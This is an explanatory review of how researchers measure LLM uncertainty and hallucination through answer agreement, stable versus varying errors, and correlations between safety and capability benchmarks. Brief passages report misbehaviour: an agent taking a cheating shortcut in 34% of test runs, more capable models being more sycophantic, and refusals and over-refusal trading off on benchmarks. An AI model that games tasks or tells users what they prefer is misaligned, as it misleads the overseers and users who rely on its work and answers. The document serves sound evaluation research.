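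Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why agreement among a base model's repeated answers can match its accuracy. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. The model could predict its training text better by giving those answers slightly less probability. Training should make such easy improvements, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one of the three steps in this argument and prove weaker versions of the other two.

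The idea was tested on models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Agreement was reliably calibrated only when base models answered in a word or a sentence. It was not reliably calibrated in models tuned to follow instructions, or in any model that reasoned step by step. According to the theory, calibration fails with step-by-step reasoning because a model can't easily predict an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

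Temperature can also change how stable a model's answers are without changing its beliefs. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and another wrong answer 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the first answer is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. At 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.988, and the chance of 15 matching samples rises to 83%. The model is the same in both cases, but a tester would be four times as likely to record a perfectly stable error at the lower temperature.

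Tuning can have a similar effect. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. In Qwen3-8B, for example, they rose from 50 to 1,768. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but these errors were still more common when the tuned models received the same plain prompts as the base models. The base version of Mistral-7B made 63 such errors, while the tuned version made 864 with a plain prompt and 1,630 with the chat format.

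Resampling did not expose most of these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each error at a temperature of 0.7, and the tuned models repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of their errors. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, which is about chance.

The AUROC of 0.51 may apply only to high-confidence errors, which made up about 5% to 16% of each tuned model's errors. Huang and colleagues describe drawing the samples for those errors, and if they calculated the AUROC from the same selection, it is weak evidence about the tuned models' other mistakes. Other tests of tuned models give better results. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for semantic entropy with GPT-4o mini on trivia questions, 0.74 on school mathematics and 0.68 on claims in biographies.

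The effect of tuning also differs between developers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option in a multiple-choice question, but Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more of the spread across options, but gpt-oss and Magistral did not. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it because the developers don't disclose enough about how they train their models.

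Answers can also vary without being wrong when a question has several right answers. If a tester asks for the name of one of Saturn's moons, a model might say Titan, Rhea, Mimas, Dione and Enceladus in five runs. Agreement is 0.2 and entropy is 1.61, the highest possible value for five samples, yet every answer is correct. Matta and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each question has exactly one correct answer. Answers may also vary when a question is vague. If it mentions "the chief" or "the album" without saying which one, the model may interpret it differently in each run.

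### Errors that repeat

Agreement separates correct from wrong answers fairly well in the running example. Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 18 pairs. The correct answer has higher agreement in twelve pairs, the wrong answer has higher agreement in two, and the answers tie in four. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (12 + 2)/18, or 0.78, compared with 0.75 for stated confidence.

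Q7 accounts for every tie and loss. Without it, the AUROC would be 1, because all the correct answers have higher agreement than Q8 and Q9. If Q7 is the only wrong answer compared with the correct ones, the AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33. This is worse than chance because the model repeats "Mercury" every time but is less consistent in its correct answers to Q4 and Q6.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. Other researchers use different names for much the same thing. For instance, *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes "stubborn" hallucinations from "transient" ones.

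Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 when Tan and colleagues compared correct answers with errors that varied. It was between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Some of that fall is built in, since they selected these errors for having no variation. More informative is that methods which don't use agreement also did worse:

| Method | AUROC on errors that varied | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
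|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Adding a second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A tester who suspects a stable misconception may therefore learn more from asking another model than from asking the same one again.

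The overall AUROC of agreement depends on how many of a model's errors are stable. If s is the share of stable errors, then

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on stable errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on scattered errors).

In the running example, this is (1/3)(0.33) + (2/3)(1), or 0.78. The formula also explains why agreement works well for some models and badly for others. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models, which write by filling in masked text over many steps. On trivia questions, disagreement had an AUROC of about 0.51 on both models' stable errors. On scattered errors, it had an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaDA and 0.88 for Dream. But 77% of LLaDA's errors were stable, compared with 30% of Dream's, so the formula gives an overall AUROC of 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.77 for Dream.

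Agreement between a model's repeated answers could also become less useful as a sign of correctness as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted errors that varied between answers and errors that were self-consistent in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The varying errors became much rarer with size, while the self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

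### How common stable errors are

The published shares range from about 10% to more than 75%, largely because researchers define stability differently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires ten identical responses. Darshan and colleagues require only that at least two of three samples match and that none of the three is correct.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied a narrower group of errors, in which a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty under a different prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already found such errors with high answer probabilities and low semantic entropy.

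| Study | Models | What counts as stable or certain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | all ten samples identical | about 12% of hallucinations |
| Darshan and colleagues | LLaDA, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | at least two of three samples match | 59–77% of hallucinations |
| Darshan and colleagues | Dream 7B | at least two of three samples match | 16–30% of hallucinations |
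| Simhi and colleagues | three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | high certainty | 9–43% of errors on questions the model can answer |
| Huang and colleagues | tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | same false answer on resampling | 68.4% of high-confidence errors |

Three samples are too few to identify a stable error reliably. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.4 and three others with probability 0.2 each, like the split on Q8. At least two of three samples will match about 66% of the time, so Darshan and colleagues' rule would usually class this near-guess as stable. The 12% figure undercounts stable errors, because one different response in ten is enough to exclude an error. The true frequency of errors like Q7 in these models probably lies between the two extremes, though the studies also differ in their questions and temperatures.

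Darshan and colleagues also acknowledge that they used agreement both to define stable errors and to try to detect them. They therefore repeated the comparison with two measures of how much the full responses differed, one based on words and the other on meaning. Stable errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set. But both measures compare the same three samples, so they are not independent of the definition.

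The best check used only information from a single run of a diffusion model, such as when it settled on each word of the answer and how its confidence changed. On LLaDA, the check's AUROC was still about 0.09 to 0.12 lower for stable errors than for scattered ones. On Dream, it was also lower for stable errors on all three question sets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. The AUROC for stable errors was between 0.60 and 0.79, so the check detected them better than chance.

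Whether an error is stable depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA's error was stable and Dream's was scattered, while the reverse happened on only 17. A tester therefore can't make one list of questions that produce stable errors and use it for every model.

### What rewording reveals

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. The imaginary model would still score six out of ten if a new wording made it get Q6 wrong and Q8 right. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured this effect in 16 models on eight benchmarks by shuffling the answer options, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt or paraphrasing the text. The models chose the option with the highest probability per token, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

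On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time whichever prompt it received, but its answer to about 60% of the questions changed under at least one prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31% of the questions. Both rates of change would tend to rise with more prompts, because one different answer is enough to count a question as changed.

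Ganesh and colleagues then used a less strict measure, calling an answer consistent if two randomly chosen prompts would give the same answer at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, which fits its focus on popular myths. Errors on Med-HALT were much more random, as if the models were guessing. The share of questions that models answered both correctly and consistently was also lower than their accuracy, which includes lucky guesses.

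Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common methods of detecting hallucinations detect consistency, not correctness. They compared the average scores of four methods on three benchmarks. Scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. Those six differences make "not correctness" too strong, though none was on TruthfulQA, where the models' errors were mostly consistent. The models were also old, and Ganesh and colleagues note that averages may hide some of a method's ability to identify individual errors.

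Letting a model look up documents reduced its errors but introduced another source of instability. A reworded question could retrieve a different document, and some errors that had been consistent became random. This might make the remaining errors easier to notice, but the user would still receive a wrong answer.

A tester may need both resampling and rewording to catch the kind of error Simhi and colleagues studied. They first confirmed that a model consistently answered a question correctly when asked directly, then used other ordinary prompts with the same meaning to produce an error. Adjusting the model's internal activity to encourage correct answers fixed up to 22% of these errors, but less than 8% of errors on questions the model could not answer. This supports the view that the model had the right answer available. If a tester only resampled the prompt that caused a high-certainty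 error, the model would look as sure as it does on Q7. The tester would find the problem by asking the question directly and getting a different answer.

### Agreement in long scientific answers

Most of these studies use questions with short answers. Müller and colleagues tested whether agreement still works when a model has to write out its reasoning. Their benchmark covers up to 20 models, but they tested long answers on 12 tuned and reasoning models. These models produced 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, with ten samples for each prompt. Responses averaged 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems and up to 2,403 on graduate-level science questions.

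Müller and colleagues compared four confidence measures on the same responses. Stated confidence was nearly always high and mostly unrelated to accuracy, although it was somewhat better for the gpt-oss models on difficult questions. P(True) was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Multiplying the confidence figures for every token gave values near zero because the responses were so long. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated across models and question sets.

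This is good evidence that agreement was the best of the four measures, but the test design may exaggerate its advantage. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and each judgement counted as a data point. Suppose seven of ten samples accept an option and three reject it. If the seven are right, the three must be wrong, so accuracy automatically rises with agreement whenever the majority is usually right. Also, three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be perfectly consistent and 75% accurate. The arithmetic questions avoid both problems because the model has to produce a number.

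The result also seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that tuning and step-by-step reasoning disrupt calibration. Müller and colleagues present their work as an extension of that earlier study. The earlier study's theory did not predict good calibration for the models they tested, but it does not rule it out, since it only identifies conditions in which calibration should emerge from training. Differences in scoring, questions and models could all contribute to the apparent conflict. Until someone applies both methods to the same responses, it is safer to use agreement to compare answers than to treat 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right.

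Müller and colleagues list three conditions in which agreement would fail as a guide to correctness: a model repeats the same error, a question has more than one valid interpretation, or the grouping step merges different answers or splits equivalent ones. They found no sign that any of these was systematic in their tests. However, all their questions had a definite answer that software or a judge model could extract, and grouping would be harder for open-ended essays. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

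### Hallucination defined as variance

Flouro and Chadwick use instability more radically, defining hallucination as disagreement between a model's answers to prompts with the same meaning. They attribute a wrong answer that stays the same to "bias or missing knowledge" rather than hallucination, and they class confident guessing as a calibration failure.

If the resamples in the running example stand in for paraphrases, the definition changes how several questions count:

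| Question | A false statement presented as true? | Variance between answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: correct, 5 of 5 agree | no | no |
| Q6: correct, 3 of 5 agree | no | yes |
| Q7: wrong, 5 of 5 agree | yes | no |
| Q8: wrong, 2 of 5 agree | yes | yes |

The main experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers removed some of its parameters in stages (pruning) and trained each smaller version to imitate a larger model's probabilities (distillation). Average agreement was 23.8% for the original model. It rose to 55.9% with 32% of the parameters removed, fell to 46.4% with 46% removed, and rose again to 51.4% with 62% removed. The researchers attribute the gain to the removal of redundant internal pathways that made the model sensitive to wording. But they compared the original only with versions that were both pruned and distilled, so the extra training could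 explain some or all of the gain.

A second set of results, with ten paraphrases of 50 prompts on each of two topics, is much less favourable. In the pruned version with the highest overall agreement, agreement on mathematics problems rose only from 0.296 to 0.316, which could be chance, and agreement on factual questions fell from 0.440 to 0.232. The answers to factual questions therefore became less stable on average, although Flouro and Chadwick say that pruning made the model settle on "stable but wrong answers" to them. They also say that the original model's answers to the mathematics problems varied in format, so some of the measured instability may not have been a change of answer.

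One example does fit Flouro and Chadwick's description. When they asked for the largest planet in ten different ways, the original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and its agreement was 0.2. The pruned model's agreement was 0.6, because six of its ten answers were "the largest planet is the sun". By their definition, the pruned model hallucinated less on this question, though most users would say it got worse. They recognise this danger and advise developers never to improve stability without also checking accuracy.

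The idea comes from statistics, where the average squared error of a numerical estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. Reducing variance therefore always helps if bias stays the same. But when answers are scored as right or wrong, reducing variance can make accuracy worse. Suppose a model asked for the hottest planet says Mercury 60% of the time and Venus, the correct answer, 40% of the time. If a developer removes the variance by making the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy falls from 40% to zero.

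The authors also have a commercial interest in the compression method, which they developed at a company called SparseTech. The paper describes the work as "patent pending". Counting only variance as hallucination makes a method that reduces variance appear to eliminate hallucination. These are reasons to want larger tests by other researchers, though they don't invalidate the measurements.

The distinction behind Flouro and Chadwick's definition is useful because unstable and stable errors have different causes, and resampling can warn of unstable errors much better than stable ones. But Ganesh and colleagues draw almost the same distinction, between random and consistent errors, and still count the consistent ones in the total. Flouro and Chadwick's definition mostly relabels the problem, and it would let a developer report fewer hallucinations from a model that made just as many false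 statements.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* trains models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain, so that semantic entropy can detect more of their errors. Under Flouro and Chadwick's definition, this training would make the models hallucinate more.

### Refusals and agents

Testers often leave out refusals when they measure agreement, which makes the result harder to interpret. Matta and colleagues exclude them before calculating the share of matching samples, and Tan and colleagues also filter them out. Suppose a model answers "Mercury" in four runs out of ten and declines to answer in the other six. Agreement is 1.0 if the tester excludes the refusals, but "Mercury" makes up only 0.4 of all responses. The six refusals may have been the best warning that the answer was unreliable.

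Refusing a question only some of the time does not necessarily mean that a model is uncertain about the facts. In the censored models that Casademunt and colleagues studied, refusals came at least partly from training that suppressed answers the models could give. Testers should therefore report how often a model refuses the same question separately from how often its answers agree.

Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so small variations can accumulate. An agent with a 95% chance of making its usual choice at each of ten steps will follow its usual path in only about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). Flouro and Chadwick use this kind of accumulation to argue that stability matters, but they did not test any agents. Different paths can also lead to the same correct result, so a change of path is weaker evidence of an error than a change in a one-line answer.

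Comparing outcomes is more useful. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. If the tester runs each task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks, and the second on only about 33% (0.8⁵). Repeating a task would expose the second agent's failures but not the first's, which are equivalent to Q7.

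An agent's conduct can also vary between runs. In peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of its attempts. At that rate, someone who watches a single run will most likely see no cheating, while five runs would include at least one shortcut about 87% of the time if the runs were independent.

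## How scores correlate across models

Correlations across models show whether models that do well on one measure also tend to do well on the others, which matters to someone choosing between them. These correlations are easy to misread because larger and better-trained models do better on almost every test.

### A single score for general ability

In the study that compared calibration scores with accuracy, Ren and colleagues also asked how closely a wide range of safety benchmarks follow general ability. They began by giving each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 benchmarks in areas such as common sense, logic, medicine and mathematics. The calculation has three steps:

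1. Rescale each benchmark so that the models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find 12 weights, one per benchmark, that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a wider spread.)
3. Take each model's weighted total as its capability score.

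If the 12 weights were all equal, each would be 1/√12, or 0.289, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score 3.46. The actual weights vary, so this is only a rough guide to the scale. By this guide, Llama 3 70B Instruct's score of 4.58 is equivalent to being about 1.3 standard deviations above average on every benchmark, and the smallest Qwen1.5 chat model's score of −7.56 is equivalent to being about 2.2 below.

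A single capability score summarises the 12 benchmarks reasonably well because models that score high on one tend to score high on the others. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair correlated at exactly that level, the capability score would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variation in all 12 sets of scores. It actually accounted for 70.8%.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They repeated the whole analysis on 27 base models.

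### Truthfulness rises with ability and resistance to sycophancy falls

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models | Correlation with capability, base models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (MC1) | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: truthfulness | 0.328 | 0.747 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: truthfulness × informativeness | 0.729 | 0.496 |
| HaluEval, conversations | 0.892 | 0.692 |
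| HaluEval, summaries | 0.342 | 0.535 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.184 | 0.465 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.656 |

Ren and colleagues compare multiple-choice TruthfulQA's correlation with their capability score, 0.812, with the average correlation between pairs of ability benchmarks, 0.675, and conclude that the test mostly measures ability. The comparison is slightly unfair because the capability score combines 12 benchmarks, which averages out some of the noise in each. A better comparison is with the 12 benchmarks' own correlations with the capability score, which average 0.83 and range from 0.615 for competition mathematics to 0.897 for medical questions. TruthfulQA's correlation is close to that average, even though it did not contribute to the score and the other 12 did, so the fairer comparison still supports the conclusion.

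In the written version, by contrast, truthfulness alone had a correlation of only 0.328 with capability for chat models. Evasive answers count as truthful, so a weak model can score well by avoiding questions. When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.729. Whether truthfulness scores simply reflect capability therefore depends partly on how the test treats abstention.

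The HaluEval results vary even more, from 0.184 to 0.892. As used here, HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in text it didn't write, which is not the same as avoiding them in its own.

More capable models were more sycophantic, which in this test means that they more often repeated back the answer a user preferred. The sycophancy test is the closest Ren and colleagues came to measuring honesty, but it isn't very close. If the imaginary model tells a user who favours Jupiter that Jupiter has the most moons, it contradicts its own neutral answer, Saturn. But a model with no settled view on a political question may agree with whoever is asking without contradicting any belief. In MASK, which establishes a model's beliefs first, honesty was also negatively correlated with training compute, at about −0.60.

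A strong negative correlation with capability is not evidence that a benchmark measures something separate from ability. The correlation between capability and sycophancy scores is −0.668, so the capability score predicts how models rank on sycophancy about as well as one ability benchmark predicts another, but in the opposite order. Ren and colleagues sometimes describe this correlation as "low", which is accurate only in the sense that it is negative, because the relationship is strong.

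### What a shared cause does to a correlation

Suppose that, across models, a truthfulness score and a calibration score have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with capability. If capability were the only thing linking them, they would still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Partial correlation measures how much association is left when capability is held constant:

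r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)].

Here x and y are the two scores and z is capability. The partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so two scores that correlate at 0.7 across all models are only weakly related among models of equal capability.

The right figure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to guess a model's calibration from its truthfulness can use the 0.7, whatever causes it. A tester deciding whether to add the second benchmark to a capability score and the first benchmark needs the 0.17, which measures how much the two benchmarks overlap beyond what capability explains.

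The formula also limits the possible correlation between two benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' results. Across 26 chat models, capability had a correlation of 0.812 with multiple-choice TruthfulQA and −0.668 with resistance to sycophancy. Because a partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1, the correlation between the two benchmarks must lie between −0.98 and −0.11. Models that scored higher on TruthfulQA therefore tended to be more sycophantic. This doesn't mean that truthfulness makes models sycophantic, because capability alone could produce a negative correlation. If it were the only link between the benchmarks, their correlation would be 0.812 × −0.668, or −0.54.

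Controlling for capability can remove too little or too much. It removes too little when the capability score is an imperfect measure of true ability. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.64 only because each correlates at 0.8 with true ability, and the capability score correlates at 0.9 with true ability. Each score then correlates at 0.72 with the capability score, and the partial correlation is 0.25 when it should be zero. But a model may also be more truthful because it knows more, and controlling for capability then removes part of what a truthfulness test is supposed to measure.

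### How much 26 models can establish

The usual 95% interval for a correlation r among n unrelated models comes from calculating

atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

and converting both ends back with tanh. For r = 0.2 and n = 26, this is 0.203 ± 0.409, which converts to an interval from −0.20 to 0.55. The formula is slightly optimistic for rank correlations.

The models in this sample are also related to one another. Eight of the 26 are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, and the rest come from only about eight other families, whose members share much of their training data and methods. Nobody can say exactly how many independent models the sample is equivalent to. The last column below assumes 12.

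| Correlation with capability | Interval for 26 unrelated models | Interval if they are worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (about the value for RMSCE with accuracy) | −0.20 to 0.55 | −0.42 to 0.69 |
| TruthfulQA, written truthfulness: 0.328 | −0.07 to 0.63 | −0.30 to 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice: 0.812 | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Resistance to sycophancy: −0.668 | −0.84 to −0.38 | −0.90 to −0.15 |

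The two largest correlations keep their sign even in the last column. The smaller ones could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive, so they are poor evidence that a benchmark is independent of ability.

A correlation is also stronger when the models range more widely, and Ren and colleagues' sample runs from half a billion parameters to 180 billion. Among models whose capability scores were only 40% as spread out, a correlation of 0.81 would fall to about 0.49 if the relation were otherwise the same. Someone choosing between several leading models is comparing a narrower range, and should expect capability to predict truthfulness less well than the correlation across the full sample suggests.

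A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a truthfulness test can have a rank correlation of 1 with ability even if all 26 models score between 90.0% and 90.5% on it. In the comments on adamk, Ren and colleagues' *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post that summarises the study, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much scores vary across models as well as the correlation. adamk, who co-wrote the study, broadly agreed.

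### Benchmarks or the history of models?

Another commenter, shash42, made the more basic objection that these correlations may reflect how developers happened to build past models. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into them. A benchmark would then correlate with capability even if capability had no effect on the scores. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusually heavy safety training.

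adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal, that they depend on the choice of models and ability benchmarks, and that they might not persist in more capable models. But adamk defended them as a practical first step in finding out which safety problems will remain as models improve.

In 2021 larger models tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, but by 2024 that tendency had reversed, which supports the objection. The post by adamk and colleagues acknowledges the shift and predicts that the same may happen with sycophancy. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 offers at least one sign of this, since it found the model less sycophantic than the company's earlier ones. One developer's audit can't establish a trend, but it does show that a more capable model need not be more sycophantic.

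Base models have had no chat or safety training, yet their correlations were 0.697 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA and −0.656 for resistance to sycophancy, close to the figures for chat models. Developers' safety training therefore can't fully explain either result. It could explain more of the change in written truthfulness, whose correlation was 0.747 for base models and 0.328 for chat models.

A developer's policy can alter a score, as a newer study shows. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks and so treats low accuracy as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions. They counted refusals as incorrect, so the model looked much less knowledgeable than it probably was. If most capable models refused such questions, the strong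 negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found between capability and safety on WMDP (−0.886 for chat models) could weaken or even reverse.

The objection is therefore right that a developer can't use these figures to predict whether its next model will be more truthful or more sycophantic, because the developer can change the training as well as the model's ability. The figures still describe the models tested, and they are a good reason to doubt a claim of improved truthfulness that rests only on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. adamk suggests calculating correlations among models trained in similar ways, ideally within one family. This would come closer to isolating the effect of ability, but in a family of only eight models, such as Qwen1.5, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

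### Do tests of the same concept agree?

Psychologists check whether a new test's scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different concepts (discriminant validity). Few AI benchmarks have an established standard to compare with, so Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and examined how scores correlated within and between groups.

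Their models came from 31 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The newest included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, so the sample is much more recent than Ren and colleagues', though still behind today's leading models. They dropped eight benchmarks and kept 48. On four of the dropped benchmarks, the best models barely outscored the typical one, and on the other four, the rankings seemed to reflect answer format more than content.

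| Comparison of average rank correlations | All 53 models | 27 older models | 26 models from October 2024 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within capability concepts minus agreement within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Agreement within capability concepts minus agreement between them | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Refusal with avoiding over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

Tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and correlations among tests of refusal, safety detection or bias were frequently close to zero or negative. Automatic hallucination detectors also agree only weakly with one another. Weak agreement does not necessarily mean that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may cover several distinct behaviours, and that a model can do well on one and badly on another.

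Scores on capability benchmarks, by contrast, correlated well within a concept and just as well across concepts, except for summarisation. A reasoning test correlated about as strongly with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test, so the labels are a poor guide to how the tests differ.

Scores on refusal and over-refusal tests were negatively related. Refusal tests give credit for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal tests give credit for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that declined everything would get full marks on the first and none on the second. The same trade-off applies to avoiding false answers and giving true ones, since a model that abstains more often will usually give fewer false answers and fewer true ones. In each case, greater willingness to answer raises one score and lowers the other.

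### Where truthfulness and honesty fit

Desai and colleagues' seven safety concepts are refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. The list does not include calibration or honesty. They classify TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge, along with MMLU and two other question sets used in their detailed analysis. They classify sycophancy as unsafe behaviour, along with WMDP and a test of advanced AI risks.

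Their results for individual questions suggest that knowledge is a reasonable place for TruthfulQA. They used a simple model from educational testing, in which the probability that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

For example, a language model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and tried to predict them in two ways. One gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the hidden results better.

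| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUROC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| a knowledge test and a reasoning test | 0.011 |
| two tests of the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| a refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

TruthfulQA is in three of the six pairs of knowledge tests. On average, allowing for a separate ability hardly improved predictions for these pairs. This result, from newer models and a different method, supports Ren and colleagues' finding, but it applies only to multiple-choice TruthfulQA, not to written answers.

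The newer evidence on sycophancy is less direct. Benchmarks in the unsafe-behaviour group, scored so that higher means safer, still had strong negative correlations with capability. But the group includes WMDP, on which models that know more automatically score worse, so this result doesn't show how sycophancy alone relates to capability.

### Agreement caused by a shared format

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests use the same question format, which is called a method effect. The classic way to detect a method effect is to measure every concept with every method, for example by testing both truthfulness and reasoning with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. If scores on the two multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly than scores on the two truthfulness tests, the format affects the scores more than the concept does.

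Existing benchmarks rarely form such a grid, so Desai and colleagues ran a regression across all the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. It predicted the correlation between each pair of tests from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched exactly against a reference, and free responses graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

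These figures probably overstate the effect of format. In this set of tests, the ones graded by a language model were all refusal tests, and all but one of the refusal tests used such a grader. Separating tests by whether a language model graded them is therefore almost the same as separating refusal tests from ability tests. Reasoning and comprehension tests correlate with each other regardless of format, but the regression counts each such pair as sharing a format and not a concept. Much of the apparent effect of format could therefore come from general ability.

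The single exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with those on a law-school admission test and on a test of synthetic reasoning problems. Even so, assuming separate abilities predicted the answers to individual questions noticeably better than assuming a shared one, so tests can rank models similarly without measuring the same thing.

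The best evidence of a method effect comes from bias benchmarks, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed far more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.72, and the gap was similar in older and newer models. Some of the agreement within benchmarks could be real, since a model that is biased about gender may also be biased about race. But that would not explain why gender scores from different benchmarks agreed so poorly, when they should agree if gender bias is a consistent trait.

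An answer format can distort a benchmark's scores, as it did in bAbI, a set of short reasoning problems that was among the benchmarks Desai and colleagues excluded. The prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Models that obeyed the instruction were marked wrong on those questions, and 47 of the models got none of the 52 right. Two tests with this kind of fault could correlate because both reward the same response to a bad instruction.

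The multiple-choice format may also have contributed to TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.812 with capability, because eight of Ren and colleagues' 12 ability benchmarks use it too. Format can't easily explain most of the correlation, since written answers scored for both truthfulness and informativeness still had a correlation of 0.729. A cleaner test would give the same models the same questions in both formats, for both TruthfulQA and an ability benchmark.

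### Is general ability just size?

The capability score, which treats general ability as one quantity, may partly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an analysis by Burnell and colleagues of 29 models from HELM, a 2022 project that tested many models under common conditions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The underlying factor that explained most variation, which Burnell and colleagues called comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

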